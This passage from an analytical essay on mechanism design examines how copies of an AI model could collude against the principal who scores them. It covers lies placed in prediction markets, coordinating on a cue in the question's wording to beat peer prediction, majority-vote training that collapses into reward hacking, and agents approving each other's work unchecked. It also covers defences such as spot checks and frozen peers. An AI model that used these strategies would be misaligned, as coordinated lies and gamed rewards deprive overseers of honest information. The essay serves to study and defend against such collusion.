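These losses deter copies only if they care more about their scores than about the result of the lie. A coalition can also save its lies for the most important questions. One such lie in a thousand questions worsens a copy's average Brier score by 0.00016, far too little for the principal to notice. A long record of accurate forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the copies are honest about an unusually important question.

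In an LMSR with *b* equal to 100, suppose the coalition believes the probability is 0.3 but moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7. It loses 25.7 on average and gives up the 8.2 it would have expected from moving the price to 0.3, so the lie costs about 33.9 in total. This total is the same for one copy or a hundred, because the other copies can leave the price at 0.7 without paying anything. If the principal had paid a hundred copies separately, at 100 times the log score each, the same lie would have cost them about 3,390 in total.

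A market protects against collusion because a lie creates a profit for someone else. An outsider who believes 0.3 expects to gain 33.9 by moving the price back from 0.7, exactly what the coalition lost. If the coalition then restores the lie, it loses another 33.9 on average. One honest trader can also correct the price fully, however many copies lied. If ten reports were averaged instead, one honest report would lower the average only from 0.7 to 0.66.

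The outsider needs enough money, though, because moving the price all the way back means risking 84.7. An outsider who can lose only 50 can lower the price to about 0.42, and one who can lose only 20 can lower it to about 0.57. A larger *b* raises the cost of the lie and the cost of correcting it by the same proportion.

The outsider also needs evidence of its own and enough confidence in it to bet against the price. A trader that treats a price of 0.7 as a sign that others know something may move the price only part of the way back, or not at all. If the coalition trades just before the market closes, nobody can respond. Closing at a random time would make such late trades harder to plan.

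If every trader in a market is a colluding copy, the principal sees only a steady price of 0.7. Direct reports would look equally unanimous, but each copy would at least lose some reward by colluding. To benefit from the market, the principal has to add a trader that doesn't share the copies' goals and has its own information and enough capital to act on it.

### Traders that learn to hold back

The coalitions discussed so far had a plan, but traders may also learn to withhold information without communicating. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) demonstrated this in a simulated financial market. In each period, two trading algorithms are given the exact value of an asset. Each submits an order without seeing the other's, while an uninformed trader buys or sells at random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets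 one price for all of them.

In this kind of market, large orders push the price towards the asset's true value and shrink the profit on every unit. Suppose an asset normally worth $100 is worth $130 today. In the researchers' model, when the market maker's response to orders is fixed, two competing traders would push the price to $120 on average. If they colluded, they would place smaller orders and push it only to $115, so the price would reveal less of what they know and they would earn 12.5% more in total.

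The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from every possible order in every situation, and updated the table after each trade. A situation consisted of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. The algorithms tried random orders at first, then increasingly chose the order with the highest estimate. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods.

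With little random trading, the algorithms' profits ended up roughly 10% above the competitive level, about three-quarters of the way to the cartel level. In the example above, this would make the price about $117.50 instead of $120.

The algorithms sustained these profits by punishing each other for placing larger orders. When the researchers forced one algorithm to place a larger order for a single period, it earned more in that period and the other lost money. In the next period both placed larger orders, and both earned less than they had before the forced order. When the researchers removed the previous price from what the algorithms could observe, the extra profits disappeared. This is strong evidence that the algorithms used past prices to enforce the smaller orders.

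With a lot of random trading, prices reveal too little about the other algorithm's orders for punishment to work. The algorithms still earned more than they would have under competition, because they learned unevenly from luck. When a large order did badly by chance, the algorithm estimated its value too low, stopped trying it, and never found out that the estimate was wrong. If the order did well by chance, the algorithm kept using it until the inflated estimate came down. Over time, both algorithms became too cautious, which raised their joint profits. When the researchers forced one of them to trade more aggressively, the other didn't react.

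In both settings, more collusion made prices less informative and left them further from the asset's true value. A principal who inferred beliefs from these prices would underestimate how sure the traders were.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, since the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is stronger for the cautious algorithms than for the ones that punished each other. The cautious traders independently learned the same mistake, which happened to be profitable, and Dou and colleagues accept that earlier researchers might not have counted this as collusion. Punishment is a response to the other trader's behaviour that keeps joint profits high, which is much closer to what a cartel does. The principal gets a less informative price in both cases, but the remedies differ. Hiding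 past prices stops the punishment, while the remedy for excessive caution is more exploration in training.

Market scoring rules remove the cartel's reason to stop trading before the price reaches its members' shared belief. If copies that share a belief trade consecutively, their total payment depends only on the final price, and its expected value is highest when that price equals their belief. The result is therefore a greater concern on ordinary exchanges, where traders profit from the gap between price and value, than in an LMSR. Copies could still learn to be too cautious in an LMSR, because larger price moves have more variable payoffs and a few bad results early in training could discourage such moves.

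These traders were also far simpler than language models, and needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies. A language model won't trade for that many periods, but it may not need to, since its training data already describes how cartels work. Galanis's traders showed little sign of strategic planning, although stronger models might plan more.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research by Goldstein and Dou on how informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise. Besides holding back information, such traders would move prices to change what other people do.

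A principal could test whether copies of a language model are coordinating by adapting the experiment in which Dou and colleagues hid past prices. The principal would run the same set of markets twice, once with a record of prices from earlier markets and once without it. If the copies' trades reveal more of their private information when the record is missing, they were probably using it to coordinate.

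## Collusion among copies when answers are checked only against each other

When the outcome becomes known, copies that lie together lose reward if each is scored separately with a Brier score, and in a market, any outsider who corrects the lie profits. Peer prediction has neither safeguard, because copies that change their answers together also change the answers they are scored against.

### A shared cue that pays better than honesty

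Suppose two copies of a model answer a yes-or-no question about each of many programs. Half of the right answers are "yes", and the copies agree 80% of the time when they judge honestly. Their answers share 0.28 bits of information per program, where one bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss.

Now suppose both copies ignore the program and answer "yes" when the question has an even number of letters and "no" otherwise. To a scorer who hasn't noticed the pattern, their answers look like coin tosses that always match. The answers share one bit of information per question, more than three times as much as the honest answers.

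The simple multi-question score, which subtracts agreement on different questions from agreement on the same question, has the same problem:

| What the two copies do | Agreement on the same question | Shared information | Multi-question score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.30 |
| Both follow the wording | 100% | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| One judges honestly, the other follows the wording | 50% | 0 | 0 |
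| Both always answer "yes" | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Following the wording avoids the penalty for always giving the same answer, because the answers vary from question to question.

This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' theorem that no equilibrium pays participants more than honesty does. The proof covers participants who alter their personal answers, but a copy that counts letters uses a different signal, which its peers can also see. The theorem assumes that participants share only their private signals, and here they also share the wording.

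A scorer who knew the cue could predict both answers from the question alone, and the copies would earn nothing. But Qiu and colleagues' expert sees only three earlier examples, far too few to identify the cue among hundreds of features.

Any group could use a cue like this, but people would have to agree on which feature to use and which answer it stands for. Copies tend to notice the same features and respond the same way, and in the experiments on tacit coordination, they often matched without trying. Still, if one copy starts basing its answers on the wording while its peer stays honest, it earns zero, so the copies have to switch together.

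### Cheap signals in peer grading

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, raised this problem for students who grade each other's essays. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance, without judging its argument. Earlier theorems assumed that each grader has only one private signal per essay. Gao and colleagues added a second signal that everyone can see without effort. They proved that, with this signal present, no mechanism that scores participants only on their reports and doesn't require the distribution of signals in advance can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward.

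The proof compares any two signals that participants could report honestly in equilibrium. Payments depend only on the reports, so they are the same whichever signal the principal wants. If the principal wants the signal that pays less, everyone does better by reporting the other one. If both pay the same, participants prefer the signal that takes no effort to the one that requires reading the essay.

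Participants can coordinate on a low-effort signal even if it is unrelated to quality. For example, Gao and colleagues point out that they could run an object's description through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. The theorem shows that every mechanism has some cases, though not necessarily all, in which honesty earns a lower reward. Copies are likely to be one of these cases, because they can agree perfectly on a cue but only imperfectly on a difficult judgment.

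*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Monroe, 2025) describes another problem with richer signals. A model that reads a program may form a graded opinion of it but have to answer "approve" or "reject". In several well-known mechanisms with two possible answers, most of the equilibria found under the usual assumptions disappear when participants see more than they can report. The principal may therefore be unable to get models to approve or reject at the cut-off it wants, even if they share no cue.

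### What shared weights add

Suppose each copy follows the wording on a random fraction *s* of questions and judges honestly on the rest. Under the multi-question score, a copy's expected score is then 0.5*s* for following the wording and 0.3(1 − *s*) for judging honestly. Following the wording scores higher once *s* is above 37.5%.

A separately trained participant couldn't get past this barrier alone. If it began to follow the wording while its peers stayed honest, it would lose reward, and training would push it back. With shared weights, an update that makes one copy more likely to follow the wording does the same to all its peers. If chance or some other part of the reward moves the shared model past 37.5%, later updates tend to move it further in the same direction. Training can therefore reach a joint strategy that no participant could profitably reach by changing only its own answers.

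The barrier is lower on hard questions. If honest copies agree only 55% of the time, honesty scores 0.05, and following the wording scores higher once *s* passes 9%. A model could learn to follow the wording only on those questions, where giving up honest answers would lower its score the least.

Selection removes the barrier entirely. If a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one whose copies score highest, a version that always follows the wording beats an honest one by 0.50 to 0.30.

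### Models trained to agree with themselves

Researchers have trained models by rewarding them for agreeing with their own answers, mainly to avoid needing an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it, so the same model produced both the answers and the key used to grade them.

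At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on three other sets of competition problems as it was before training. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, it at first improved about as fast as a model trained on the right answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, at 75% of the accuracy the other model eventually reached. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward rose sharply. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

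*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. The reward still helps at first, because a model that gets a problem right 60% of the time learns to get it right every time. Copies of the model can agree even more simply by giving the same answer to every problem.

In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained on majority votes learned to put the same wrong answer in the answer box, while the reasoning above it stayed mostly intact. Their scores on coding and general knowledge tests barely changed, so a principal who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

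Shafayat and colleagues found that collapse came sooner on harder problems. When they trained a model only on the easiest third of DAPO, it kept improving through three passes over the data and did about as well as one trained on the correct answers to the full set. This fits the lower barrier on hard questions, but those are often the questions where a principal most needs help.

These experiments show that training can find a joint strategy that gets a high reward and gives the principal no information. They don't show that training would find a cue in the wording, because their reward was cruder than most peer prediction. A multi-question score would have given no reward for the same answer to every problem. The early gains should also be interpreted cautiously, since *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that improvements in training without labels can come from spurious rewards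 or from test questions in the training data.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found that a fixed bonus for rare answers prevents collapse if it is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but not if it is added afterwards. The bonus keeps the right answer from disappearing, but it gives the model no information about which answer is right. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly says that safeguards for majority voting reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

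### Checking a random share of the answers

Gao and colleagues propose comparing a random share of answers with trusted ones and giving a fixed reward for the rest. Each copy's reward then depends only on its own answer and the trusted one, so the copies gain nothing by coordinating. Using peer prediction for the unchecked answers makes things worse, because it rewards copies for matching the group's answer and the checks have to outweigh that reward.

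In the example above, suppose a trusted reviewer also agrees with honest copies 80% of the time, the principal scores checked answers in the same way, and reading a program carefully takes effort equivalent to 0.03 of reward. If unchecked answers earn a fixed reward, checking 10% of answers is enough to make honesty worthwhile. With peer prediction, honest copies earn 0.27 per answer after subtracting the effort of reading, while copies that follow the wording earn 0.50 on every unchecked answer. The principal would have to check 46% of answers before the group earned more by being honest. If checked answers counted ten times as much, the required checking rate would fall to 1% with fixed rewards and about 7% with peer prediction.

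Gao and colleagues prove that fixed pay never needs more checks than the combined method for any of the mechanisms they examined. They also cite their earlier study, in which such a system worked well over three years in a large class.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, aim to "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. In their simulations of 50 workers, several peer prediction methods motivated effort about as well as checking half of the answers, and two did better than checking 60%. However, careless workers in the simulations answered at random. That may describe tired people working separately, but it leaves out the shared cue, the main problem with copies.

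Random checks work only if the principal can verify the answers to some questions and the copies can't tell which questions those are. Otherwise the copies can be honest on the checkable questions and follow the wording on the rest. A few checks can also show when to stop training. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, setting aside 1% of the DAPO problems with their answers was enough to find the point just before the collapse.

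A program can sometimes check a model's evidence even when it can't check the model's conclusion. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two agents with the same weights judged each other's work over ten episodes. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after receiving the complete log, which was too long to send. After each episode, the agents were told whether the work had been correct. It was correct 87% of the time, so an agent that followed the rule usually found out that it should have accepted the work. Both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes. After training with a reward that depended on whether the log had arrived, they did so in 1.0%, with no detectable loss of skill at their own tasks.

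This is good evidence that training can stop copies from approving each other's work without checking it, but weaker evidence about false reports, because "accept" was usually the accurate verdict and the agents' mistake was breaking the rule.

### Hiding the cue or subtracting it

If each copy receives a differently worded question, it can no longer use the number of letters to predict what the others will answer. *Co-rewarding* similarly trains on rephrased questions, although its aim is to make training stable. Rephrasing removes only cues in the wording. Copies could still use the program's length or the first letter of its name, or agree without any cue by always giving the same answer.

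In response to Gao and colleagues, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) propose in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* that the principal also ask for the low-effort signals and pay extra for information beyond them. In their essay example, a grader who notes only the length and the quality of the writing has 98.8% of the information that a careful grader shares with others. Once the principal accounts for those two signals, the careful grader has 2.8 times as much information about another grader's view of the essay's quality. But the amounts are tiny, so the principal has to weight the part of the payment for the essay's quality about 760 times as heavily as the part for writing.

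This method assumes that careful graders know what careless ones would say and that at least two graders find careful work worthwhile. It also works only for cues that participants report, and colluding copies have no reason to report theirs. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) calls the method a partial solution.

The principal can also try to produce the cue itself. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* to catch crowd workers who copy answers from a language model. They asked a model the same questions and measured how far workers agreed beyond what its answers would predict. They tested this on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, replacing some of the human workers with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. A randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen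 cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% without adjusting for the model's answers.

The adjustment suits human workers better than copies. If the principal wants the copies' own judgment, subtracting another copy's answer would also remove much of their honest agreement. The principal could instead show a copy the question without the program and subtract only that copy's answer. This could correct for cues in the wording, but only if the extra copy responds to the same cues.

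### Different models and frozen peers

Peers from another model family are less likely to pick the same cue. Zhang and colleagues found that two samples from one model still had information in common after the researchers accounted for a different model's answers, so some of what copies share seems to be specific to their model. Qiu and colleagues' scores also worked with a mix of model families, but none of the models in that test were trying to coordinate on a cue.

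Using different models makes coordination harder but doesn't prevent it. Every model can see how long a question is, and models that train against each other for long enough might learn a convention of basing their answers on length, much as Dou and colleagues' trading algorithms learned to restrain their orders.

A more direct remedy is to freeze the peer's weights. If the frozen peer answers honestly, a copy in training scores 0.30 for honesty and zero for following the wording, no matter how far it drifts. Shafayat and colleagues similarly took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed throughout training. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the peak reached when the answers changed during training.

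However, the model learns to predict the frozen peer, including its mistakes. Friedl and colleagues identified the same problem with human evaluators, and it is worse here if the peer shares the blind spots of the model in training. *Co-rewarding* also uses a slowly updated teacher, which can correct some of its mistakes as it learns. But a teacher that follows the trained model can also pick up its bad habits after a delay.

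### Payments designed to resist collusion

Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, designed payments that make unanimous answers unprofitable. They need at least four reports, and the principal has to know the prior probabilities. In their example, 80% of plumbers are good, and customers are satisfied with a good plumber 90% of the time and with a bad one 15% of the time. For four customers, their constraints give these payments:

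| Review | What the other three say | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | exactly one says "good" | 7.11 |
| "Good" | exactly two say "good" | 5.42 |
| Either | anything else | almost nothing |

Honest customers earn 1.37 on average, and a customer who lies alone expects to lose at least 1. Four copies that all follow the same cue earn almost nothing, because they always agree.

But the copies can earn more by always submitting three "bad" reviews and one "good" one. The three earn 7.11 each and the fourth earns almost nothing, for an average of 5.33, nearly four times the honest payment. An independent customer would refuse to be the fourth, but copies trained on their total reward get the same reward whichever of them is paid. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that no payment scheme can work when one party controls every participant.

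The payments work better when some participants stay outside the coalition and report honestly. In 5,000 simulated problems where colluders couldn't share their rewards, protecting against collusion added almost nothing to the cost while fewer than a third of participants colluded, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that. If more than half collude, no payment can make honesty each colluder's best choice regardless of what the others do.

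Colluders who share their rewards are harder to deter, but in theory one honest report is enough to deter them, even if a single party controls all the other reports. The principal can set the payments so that the coalition's total is a proper score for predicting the honest report, though these payments can be very large. A principal who knows which report is honest could instead use it as a spot check, which would require smaller payments.
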